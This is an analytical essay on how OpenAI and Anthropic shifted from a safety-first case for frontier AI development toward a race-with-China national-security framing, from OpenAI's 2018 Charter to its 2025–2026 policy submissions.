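# How AI labs came to justify speed by the need for democracies to lead China

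## What AI labs said about safety and speed before mid-2024

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers and makes the Claude models. These companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Their leaders have also repeatedly warned in public that such AI could be catastrophic, which raises the question of why they build it.

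For years, the labs mainly argued that somebody was going to build advanced AI, so it had better be a developer who took more care than the others and let safety work keep pace with the models' abilities (the safety-first rationale). From mid-2024, they increasingly argued in their essays and submissions to the US government that democracies must stay ahead of rival states, above all China, and that this necessity justifies building fast (the national-security framing).

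A lab can hold both views at once, but they conflict because being careful takes time and a race leaves little of it. The older answer relied on an idea that predates every company now using it except Google.

### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks, the dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He started from the premise that nobody can reliably stop a feasible and potentially very profitable technology in a world of many independent powers and patchy surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could end humanity.

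People can still influence when technologies arrive. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Bostrom took his examples from biology and nanotechnology, the hoped-for engineering of machines at the scale of atoms. He argued that governments should promote vaccines and antiviral drugs and delay the development of biological weapons. He also wanted them to have defences against hostile nanomachines in place before many powers could make the machines, because a technology that many parties share is very hard to take back.

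Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to hurry. He argued that people would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that if it came early it could help with other threats. He also reasoned that a development that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a country "we" consider responsible makes it, in which case it is welcome because it adds to our superiority over potential enemies. So the idea that it matters who gets a technology was already present in 2002, but only as a qualification. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom recommended moving away from national security through unilateral strength and towards an international system that could prevent arms races.

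The principle is hard to apply to AI itself, because the tools for making an advanced AI model safe are mostly techniques for training and examining such models. With viruses, by contrast, a government can fund a laboratory that develops vaccines and close one that develops weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the US Senate in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that the danger of AI and its solution are "often coupled", and that a company at the frontier is therefore well placed to develop the solution.

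That step changed what the principle recommends. Bostrom wanted to withhold resources from the dangerous technology and put them into the protective one. The labs proposed to build the dangerous technology themselves while putting unusual effort into protection, which shifted the question from which projects should go first to who should run them. Their version is also more fragile, because it works only if a careful lab adds more to safety than to the overall speed of development, including the speed of every competitor that copies or chases it.

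### OpenAI, from the Charter to 2023

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and declared that its primary duty was to humanity. Its safety-first rationale for building advanced AI was that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

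OpenAI's Charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

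The promise in OpenAI's Charter to drop out and help a rival project was meant to ease the pressure to rush. Two labs near the finish might each be tempted to skip some testing because the other might. If the one behind dropped out and lent its staff to the leader, the leader would lose that reason to hurry and gain people to do the testing. Keeping the promise would have required OpenAI to give up nearly everything a company competes for. However, OpenAI itself would judge whether the other project was value-aligned and whether its chances of success had passed one half, and the Charter gave no outsider a say. Nothing in the wording required the safer project to be in the United States or another democracy.

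OpenAI has since given the promise up. Its new principles of April 2026 no longer include it, Euronews (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argued for releasing models early and often. The company reasoned that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one because people and governments could get to know weak systems before strong ones existed, and could write rules while the stakes were fairly low. It also reasoned that mistakes would then happen while models were still too weak to cause irreversible harm.

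This argument for releasing products does not depend on there being a foreign rival. OpenAI conceded that the argument might stop holding, and said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race".

OpenAI called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, since its best safety work had come from its most capable models. Its criterion was "that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". A lab could meet this condition at any speed, since capability progress could double from one period to the next as long as safety progress more than doubled. OpenAI also gave no unit for either quantity, so nobody outside the company, and probably nobody inside it, could check whether the ratio was rising.

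Other parts of the essay proposed stronger measures, which would have bound OpenAI along with everybody else. OpenAI wanted independent audits before the release of new systems, and it wanted governments to have insight into training runs above a certain size. It thought the most advanced efforts might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of compute, the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, used to train a model. It also thought labs would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that this could be right even if the technical problems were solved, to give society time to adapt.

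The company wrote one sentence about rival states. After saying that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, it added that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". It did not name China or base any policy on this point.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

A few weeks later, Anthropic published the fullest version of the safety-first rationale, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the OpenAI models that first made many researchers take this trend seriously, had required about a 250-fold increase. Based on these numbers, Anthropic put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent, wording that now looks very cautious.

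Anthropic argued that if AI was coming that fast, safety researchers had to study models close to the dangerous ones. It said the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods worked only on large models, including its own Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow a written set of principles. Researchers also needed to see how well a method held up as models grew. And if large models did turn out to be very dangerous, people would want evidence that only experiments on large models could supply. Anthropic said one of its key goals was to "differentially accelerate this safety work". Both the wording and the idea come from Bostrom, but Anthropic planned to do this while also building the hazardous technology itself.

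Anthropic said that research motivated by safety must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It said it balanced these concerns partly by not publishing most of its work on capabilities, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

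Anthropic showed restraint in holding back Claude, which was probably expensive. But it decided how far it could go by looking at what its competitors had already released. A lab that follows this rule avoids starting a race but has no way of stopping one, because its limit rises each time competitors release something more advanced.

The essay did give a more absolute reason for restraint. Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it planned for a range of possibilities. Existing techniques might be nearly enough, or catastrophe might be a serious possibility that a large scientific effort could avert. Safety might also be essentially unsolvable, in which case nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm". If the problem were just short of unsolvable, the company could imagine channelling everyone's efforts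 into safety research "and halting AI progress in the meantime". It said it should act as though the bad cases might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

In a March 2023 essay, Anthropic said that the dangers of AI itself could be grounds for stopping. It counted competition among the hazards, because fast progress might set off races that led "corporations or nations" to deploy AI they could not trust. The essay did not present winning such a race as a goal.

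In *Anthropic*, a public note on the essay, Andy Matuschak found it "awfully unpersuasive" because it did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all "face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. He also said the essay did not explain why other labs would take notice of Anthropic's safety work. The objection about incentives is a good one. The nearest thing to an answer in the essay was a plan to make commitments that outsiders could read and check, under which Anthropic would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. That plan became the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Whether such a policy holds under pressure from money and rivals has to be judged by what the company did later.

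### Slowing a technology and slowing a rival

In all these texts, when the labs talked about slowing down, they meant AI development in general, including their own. The broad export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022 instead limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. People sometimes call both "slowing AI", which causes a lot of confusion.

Suppose, using invented dates, that an American lab is on course to reach some dangerous capability in 2030 and a Chinese lab in 2031. A limit that binds both, such as a cap on the growth of compute, might push the dates to 2032 and 2033, giving safety researchers two more years before the capability exists anywhere. Export controls that work as intended might leave the American date at 2030 and push the Chinese one to 2033. That would widen the gap from one year to three, but the capability would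 still first appear in 2030.

The longer gap can serve as a safety margin if the leader uses part of it for testing and repairs that a closer race would have ruled out. But the leader may just as well use the extra years to get further ahead, and export controls do nothing to prevent that. In Bostrom's terms, export controls do not slow a dangerous technology at its frontier. They fall under his exception for countries that "we" consider responsible, so their value depends on whether that judgement is right.

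Limiting everyone is also harder in practice than slowing a foreign rival, which probably explains much of what followed. A limit on everyone needs competitors' consent or a law that binds them, and eventually some understanding with Beijing. A government can slow a foreign rival on its own authority, without requiring domestic companies to give anything up.

### The China argument before 2024

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He reportedly said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded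 that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

This is a magazine's report of a private conversation and should be weighed accordingly. If it is accurate, Altman was pitching a race with China to intelligence officials while OpenAI was drafting a public promise to withdraw from races. That promise appeared in its 2018 Charter, which OpenAI said it had spent two years refining.

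Other technology companies used the argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate that restricting American work on things like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. The argument took official form in March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report. Congress had created the commission, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it. The commissioners wrote that the United States must "win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). They asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

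The commission matters to the history of the export controls, but it was a government body, so its report is not evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic thought. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, names Jason Matheny among the people behind the controls. Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, before working on the commission and then in the White House. Some people were worried about both AI itself and China well before the labs combined the two concerns in public.

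In the first half of 2023, Altman was publicly saying something quite different from the 2017 pitch. On 10 June he spoke by video link to a conference in Beijing. Zheng reported in *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* that he wanted China to play a key role in shaping the rules. "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher," he said. He said China had some of the best AI talent in the world, and that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, needed the best minds from everywhere. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, he pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a model of how the world had come together over a dangerous technology.

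Altman had reasons to please that audience, as he had reasons to alarm the earlier one, so neither speech proves what he believed. Together, they are a reason to judge a lab by what it asks governments to do and which restrictions it would accept on itself, rather than by how warmly or coldly it talks about China.

### Replaced, extended or abandoned

When a lab begins to cite competition with China, it may have extended, replaced or abandoned its safety-first rationale. It has *extended* the rationale if it still treats AI's own dangers as a reason for restraint and sees staying ahead of China as the way to make restraint possible. It has *replaced* the rationale if rivalry is now its reason for speed and safety is something to manage along the way. It has *abandoned* the rationale if it withdraws the limits and promises that gave the rationale force, whatever it says about China.

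The last verdict concerns promises where the other two concern reasons, so they can come apart. A lab could argue to Washington from China alone and still keep every one of its testing rules. It could also delete a promise for commercial reasons and never mention China. Four questions help to tell the cases apart in any given statement:

1. What reason does the lab give for speed? A reason for building AI at all is not yet a reason for building it fast.
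2. Do AI's own dangers count as a reason for restraint, or only the danger that somebody else gets there first?
3. What does the lab want the lead for? It might want time for safety work, or bargaining power, or military superiority.
4. What limits does the lab accept for itself or request from governments? Limits that bind only China do not count as restraint by the lab.

Amodei's Senate testimony of 25 July 2023, six weeks after Altman's speech, already contained both arguments. Amodei asked why anyone should develop the technology if its risks are so severe. His answer included its benefits, such as faster progress against cancer, and the link between the danger and its solution. He also argued that giving up AI in the United States would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". The written text does not name China.

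Amodei's argument about adversaries was only an argument against giving up the technology. A senator could have accepted it and still wanted the labs to go slowly, and Amodei gave no other reason for haste.

Amodei spent most of the testimony on the dangers of AI. The phrase "national security" comes up often, and in 2023 it mainly meant what AI might help terrorists or other malicious people do. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether its models could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon, and found that they could supply some, but unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, AI would be able to supply all of them within two to three years.

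Amodei wanted the lead so that the country could regulate AI. He said securing the supply of chips and chipmaking machines would give the country "breathing room" to hold its companies to strict rules and still stay ahead. Under the rules he proposed, new models would have to pass a battery of safety tests before release and be checked at intervals during training. He told the senators that such rules might slow the whole field considerably and that this "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped companies would instead race to be the first to deploy safely.

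Judging by these answers, Amodei's testimony extends the safety-first rationale. He treated the lead over adversaries as a limited amount of time, and he asked Congress to use it to impose rules that would bind Anthropic.

The argument depends on there being a lead to protect and a rival close enough to threaten it. In the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley pressed the panel on what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips. Amodei agreed that it was a serious worry. He wanted chip factories in the United States sooner, since he thought they would take five to seven years and the dangers he feared were two or three years away. But another witness, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had visited the main Chinese AGI institutes a month earlier, thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat.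 He said the Chinese intended to lead but so far had mostly built copies that were not nearly as good as the American originals.

Unlike Amodei and the senators, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, separated defences against rogue AI from safety rules. He said the United States and its allies should develop the defences and keep some of that research secret. But he told the subcommittee that "we need to agree with China" on safety rules, because a dangerous system built anywhere could do harm everywhere.

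## OpenAI's case for "democratic AI", 2024 to early 2026

On 25 July 2024, a year after Amodei's Senate testimony, Sam Altman made rivalry with authoritarian states the centre of OpenAI's public case. His Washington Post op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", presented a choice between two futures and said "There is no third option", as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). In the first, the United States and its allies build AI that spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it. In the second, states or movements that "don't share our values" use AI to strengthen their hold on power.

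Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race would rule the world, and China's aim of leading by 2030. He expected authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, to force American companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and develop new cyberweapons to use against other countries. The day before the op-ed appeared, he told Axios (2024) that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win and that Washington was not taking this seriously enough.

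All of these fears are about what the wrong people would do with AI that works as intended. In its February 2023 essay, OpenAI had put a different fear first, that of a misaligned superintelligence. Altman's description of two possible futures leaves out that danger, even though a democracy could win the race he described and still lose control of the AI it had built.

### Four proposals, with safety in the last

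Altman asked for four things. The first was better defences against hackers who might steal training data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also wanted many more data centres and power plants, arguing that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI". His third request was a "commercial diplomacy" policy to settle how the United States would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and what chips, data and code other countries' data centres could hold. Finally, he wanted new international norms for developing and deploying AI, with a focus on safety and a role for the Global South, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*.

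The fourth proposal, which was also the vaguest, covered safety. Altman mentioned two possible models for an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which the US government set up in 1998, keeps the internet's addresses consistent. Of the two, only an agency like the IAEA would have reason to check whether labs were breaking a limit on dangerous training runs. In June 2023, Altman had held up the IAEA as an example of the whole world coming together, but now it was one option in a plan for a "U.S.-led global coalition".

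In 2023 OpenAI had treated safety as a condition of going ahead. According to Ma, Altman now argued that the democratic vision had to prevail before the world could make the most of AI and keep its risks down. On that view, anything that helps the United States win also helps safety, and a lab no longer has to show that its safety work is keeping pace.

Some critics said the plan suited OpenAI well. The Decoder called Altman's worry about authoritarian control reasonable but compared his proposals to a wish list for raising the company's profits. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion", as every emerging technology sector does when it hopes for subsidies. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbies for AI safety laws, agreed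 with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, but called those measures insufficient.

A proposal can be right even if the person making it would profit from it. Protecting model weights would cost OpenAI money, and it also makes sense under the safety-first rationale, because someone who stole a model would not have to keep the original lab's safeguards. But none of the first three proposals would slow OpenAI down, and the fourth would do so only if governments chose a strict approach over a loose one.

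### The October 2024 statement on national security

Three months later, the Biden White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI responded the same day. OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development" and that allied countries should understand how AI could protect people, deter adversaries and even prevent conflict. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on defending computer networks, and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience.

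OpenAI said that safety, democratic values, responsibility and accountability would guide this work. It defined safety as protecting people from harm, and promised to review each proposed use. It also noted that its usage policies forbade using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

These were real limits that OpenAI accepted for itself, but they governed what customers could do with a finished model. They did not address the questions in the 2023 essay, such as how fast to train the next model or who should audit it first. OpenAI could also easily revise the limits. In July 2026 it published new principles for national security and police work, which it described as "an evolution in our approach", partly because of changes in the global threat environment.

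### The Economic Blueprint

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration, OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, *AI in America*, with a foreword by Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs. The Blueprint called AI "a race America can and must win". The Decoder's *OpenAI paints China as AI bogeyman in America First pivot* interpreted it as a repositioning for the new president. Lehane told Fox News that the American lead was not guaranteed and that many of the Blueprint's policies were designed to maintain it.

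In the Blueprint, OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI shaped by "the values the US has always stood for". It named three of these values: a free market with fair competition; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow clear safety standards and are held accountable when they don't; and preventing governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states.

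None of the three values gives voters or their representatives a say over the technology, though a reader might expect that from the word "democratic". The first two protect companies and their customers, and the third restrains governments. A lab could meet the whole definition while deciding for itself how fast to build systems that it thinks might be catastrophic.

Lehane's foreword supported this with a story about cars. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour. American officials cleared the way for the car instead, and the United States got the industry. The story is a fair warning about regulating a technology before anyone understands it, but it leaves out the federal safety standards that Congress imposed on car makers in 1966, after decades of mounting road deaths. Car makers could learn from crashes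 in this way because no single crash was irreversible. In 2023, OpenAI had not assumed that this would stay true of AI.

The Blueprint's argument about money is weaker. OpenAI estimated that global funds held $175 billion for AI projects, and asserted that whatever the United States failed to attract would flow to projects backed by China, strengthening the Communist Party. But investors could also put the money into Europe, the Gulf or another industry, and many American and European funds could not easily invest in Chinese AI even if they wanted to. OpenAI offered no evidence for its two-way split, which has the same structure as Altman's two futures.

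OpenAI also wrote about safety in the Blueprint. It wanted companies to keep AI from producing sexual images of children and to label synthetic images and audio. It wanted the government to help prevent criminals, terrorists and foreign states from misusing frontier models, and a US-led coalition to work towards shared safety standards. It cited its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities. It also proposed that companies volunteer to develop tests with federal experts, who have access to secret intelligence, and that in return the federal government exempt those companies from state laws on the same risks.

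### The March 2025 submission to the White House

When the Trump administration invited ideas for an AI Action Plan, OpenAI expanded the Blueprint into a fifteen-page submission. Lehane (2025) addressed it to the White House science office on 13 March and opened by quoting the president on America's "global dominance". Anthropic also responded to the consultation.

Since January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Lehane judged it "at best on par with several US models" but took it as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and pointed to Chinese laws that could compel it to hand over user data or tamper with its models. Such laws are a good reason to keep a model out of a power station, but they are weaker evidence that the state runs the company, which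 belongs to a private hedge fund.

In a paper about democratic AI, Lehane credited China with four strategic advantages. China can marshal resources quickly, and it can press AI on countries that depend on its infrastructure loans. The other two advantages came from rules made by elected legislatures in democracies. He argued that China benefits when American states regulate AI companies and when democratic countries fail to protect AI training from copyright claims.

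He also set out OpenAI's expectations for the technology, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one gain in intelligence takes ten times the resources, a second gain of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount. He added that the cost of using a given level of ability falls about tenfold every year, and that the spending pays off because each gain in intelligence is worth far more than the one before.

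Lehane used these claims to argue for more investment, but they also suggest that a lead is hard to keep. On the same invented scale, a country with a tenth of America's resources would be only one step behind. And if costs keep falling tenfold a year, today's frontier abilities will soon be cheap for everyone. Lehane did not discuss this problem, which matters if OpenAI wanted to use a lead to gain time for safety work.

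**Relief from state laws.** Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. He wanted the federal government to offer AI companies a voluntary partnership that would give them a single "front door" in Washington, classified information about threats, and protection from liability. Companies that joined would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. He acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. As an example of such state rules, he gave SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor had vetoed it the previous September.

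Lehane's argument against state AI laws involves China because US states can enforce their laws more easily against a company in San Francisco than against one in Hangzhou. That is true, but how much China gains depends on how much the laws slow American labs, which Lehane did not estimate. A single binding federal law would also have resolved the patchwork of state rules, but he proposed a partnership "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" instead. In 2023, OpenAI had wanted independent audits.

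This proposal contains most of what Lehane wrote about the dangers of AI. Federal experts would help companies address risks that frontier models make worse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also look for back doors in foreign models. These dangers come from people who misuse a model or tamper with it, not from a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

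In its last days, the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for the sale of advanced chips. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but admit many more countries to the top one and scrap the caps on how much compute each could buy. China and its close partners would stay in the bottom tier, under tighter controls. He also wanted a worldwide ban on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei chips.

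The proposal treats China both as a country to keep chips from and as a rival seller whose products other countries will buy if American ones are not available. Lehane described the competition for buyers in commercial terms, comparing the "total addressable market", meaning the world minus China and its few allies, with the countries that would prefer to build on American technology. He mentioned the theft of chips, designs and model weights, but did not address whether spreading frontier AI widely might itself be dangerous, the worry Bostrom had raised about hazardous technologies.

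**Copyright.** AI companies train their models on text and images, much of it under copyright, and several copyright owners had sued OpenAI for doing so. Lehane argued that training is fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He tied this to national security, writing that if Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

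American companies without fair use could still buy licences and use older works and government-owned material, though the submission compares full access with none. Licences cost money and might favour the richest labs. This is a serious objection, but it does not show that American companies would lose the race. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had already criticised Altman's position when the op-ed came out. In a comment reported by GZERO Media, she noted the irony that he worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI, but not about AI companies "stealing training data from the people who created it". Lehane did not mention any danger from AI in this part of the submission.

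On infrastructure, Lehane repeated the claim that money would go to Chinese-backed projects if America was slow, though he now put the sum at "hundreds of billions" instead of $175 billion. He asked for tax credits, loans, and government purchases and guarantees. He also wanted new power lines on the scale of the interstate highways, and zones where data centres and power plants could get permits faster. Companies building there might skip environmental review under a national security waiver, "given the global competition for AI leadership".

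Infrastructure was the most expensive part of OpenAI's case, and the company raised it repeatedly. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) told the White House that the sites it had announced for Stargate, its data-centre programme, came to nearly seven gigawatts and over $400 billion of investment in three years. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the company that she feared it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees". OpenAI had already asked for "federal backstops" for AI infrastructure in the January Blueprint. In May 2026 Lehane (2026) told congressional leaders that compute was a matter of national security.

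Lehane called the federal government's use of AI "unacceptably low" and contrasted it with China's targets for its administration and military. He wrote that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, while the commercial equivalent took one to three. He saw "no clear evidence" that the extra time better protected government data. He proposed a faster process, temporary waivers for tests with real data, and quicker clearances for labs to work on secret projects. He also wanted the government to pay for models trained on classified material.

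The delay Lehane described may well be wasteful, and agencies would still have had to carry out checks before using a model. But he judged security here by whether outsiders could get at the data. He did not discuss whether an agency could rely on the model itself, although he proposed using such models for geospatial intelligence and classified nuclear work.

In his submission, Lehane used the names China, PRC and CCP more than thirty times and the word "safety" three times. One use was in the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which he suggested "reimagining". The other two were in a recommendation that American diplomats represent companies' interests in standards bodies and encourage other countries to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". He did not use the word "humanity", and he used "aligned" only to describe countries and infrastructure.

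Word counts can mislead, because a company answering a White House that wants dominance will naturally write about dominance. The omission is striking mainly because Lehane also wrote in the paper that the industry was approaching AGI and saw no reason for progress to stop. Two years earlier, OpenAI had the same expectation and concluded that labs would probably need to slow down together at critical moments.

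### OpenAI for Countries and the Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI turned the export proposal into its own programme, OpenAI for Countries. The company helps foreign governments build data centres and adopt its products, and partner countries invest in Stargate in the United States. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI listed three principles: to extend its technological lead, to build a broad coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and to keep the most advanced infrastructure in America.

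The first partner OpenAI announced was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties. OpenAI had defined democratic AI partly as preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens, but it was now helping to build a giant computing centre for a government that its citizens cannot vote out.

OpenAI answered in general terms in its security paper, which did not name the Emirates. The company said it consulted the American officials responsible for export controls. It promised that nobody would get access to its models or systems without its direct approval, and that it would assess the risks before each new deployment. It also conceded that some advanced models might pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It argued that countries that wanted to build on democratic AI needed an alternative to the authoritarian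 kind.

This is a good answer to the fear that chips or model weights will leak to China. It does less to address the fear that a partner government will use legally bought AI to watch its own people, because OpenAI's approval of staff and its locks on the data centre do not control how a ministry uses the AI's answers. The case for going ahead must then be that the Emirates would otherwise buy from China, and that American influence is better than none. That may be right, but it is an argument about which great power a country sides with, and it would apply equally to any friendly autocracy.

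Under Lehane's tiers, an autocracy could already count as a suitable place for democratic AI if it was friendly to Washington and kept restricted technology from reaching China. The top tier was for countries that commit to using AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedoms, but it also included "American allies", without any further test of how they govern. The middle tier was only for countries with a history of letting restricted technology reach China.

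The promise to assess risks before deployment is nonetheless the clearest trace of the older rationale in OpenAI's foreign policy. Under it, the company might refuse to install a model somewhere because of what the model can do. OpenAI kept that decision for itself, as it had in the Charter.

### The complaint about distillation

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House committee on competition with China about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The memo was titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American frontier labs, according to *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026). Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated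 methods" of getting round its defences.

The think tank FDD, which favours a hard line on China, summarised the allegations in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had hidden their access behind third-party routers and used unauthorised resellers. It also described possible attempts to override the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from helping with chemical and biological weapons.

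The evidence came from OpenAI's own monitoring of its accounts, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so the details deserve some caution. The general practice is less doubtful, since Mahmood told the committee that all the major American AI companies, including Google and Anthropic, had made similar accusations against Chinese companies.

The detail about weapons connects the complaint to safety, because if a developer can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, OpenAI's care in training the original does not protect anyone from the copy. A lab with a safety-first rationale would have good reason to raise this with Congress.

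But the complaint also weakens the argument for speed. If Chinese labs advance by copying American models, each stronger model OpenAI releases helps them improve too, so moving faster widens the gap less than it seems to. Better protection against copying would widen it, and holding the strongest models back for a while, as Anthropic did with the first Claude, might as well. A careful lab at the frontier has to count its copiers' progress as part of its own effect on the world, and OpenAI had now told Congress that this effect was large.

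### The word "safely"

The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, and that the word had been in every previous filing with the IRS. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability, had noticed the change first and discussed it in an essay for The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

The tax forms confirm the removal. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A second sentence said OpenAI aimed to develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology". In the form for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI cut the mission to one sentence: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

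But Fortune was wrong about the history. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared every filing since 2016 and found that "safely" was added only in 2022. Earlier versions mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 form was the first with no reference to safety in the mission.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The new sentence also opened OpenAI's 2018 Charter, written when the safety-first rationale was at its strongest. Elsewhere on the 2024 form, the company still wrote of AI "that safely benefits humanity" and described the safety committee it had set up that May. The other deletion probably matters more, because a company that had just restructured to give investors a large stake could hardly keep calling itself unconstrained by a need for financial return.

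China had nothing to do with it either. OpenAI's policy papers are better evidence of how the company linked its mission to the rivalry with China. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) quoted the new mission sentence and said that OpenAI advanced this mission by building "democratic AI".

### OpenAI's answers to the four questions

In these papers, OpenAI's main reason for speed is that China is close behind, and its second is economic growth. OpenAI had already cited the rivalry with China in the July 2024 op-ed, and by March 2025 Lehane was using it in arguments about copyright law and environmental permits.

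In making this case, OpenAI rarely treats AI's own dangers as a reason for restraint. It mentions misuse and theft, but its usual remedy is more security and closer work with the government. The main exceptions are the October 2024 bans on harmful uses and the risk reviews for foreign deployments. The risk that a system could escape its makers' control is not part of the argument.

OpenAI wanted an American lead to spread American technology, and with it American values, markets and influence. It also expected the lead to bring jobs and new industry at home. Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that a secure lead would give the country room to regulate its own companies strictly, whereas OpenAI cited the narrow lead as a reason to regulate them less.

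OpenAI mostly accepted limits that it set itself or could decline: its usage policies, the Preparedness Framework, and voluntary tests with the government. It asked governments for firm limits on China and for relief from any limits that American states might place on OpenAI. It did not put limits on the frontier labs' own progress at the centre of its case again until its proposal of November 2026.

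By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had replaced the safety-first rationale in its appeals to Washington with the case for democratic AI. It had not fully abandoned the earlier rationale, because it still tested its models under its own rules, and until April 2026 its Charter included a promise to step aside for a safer rival.

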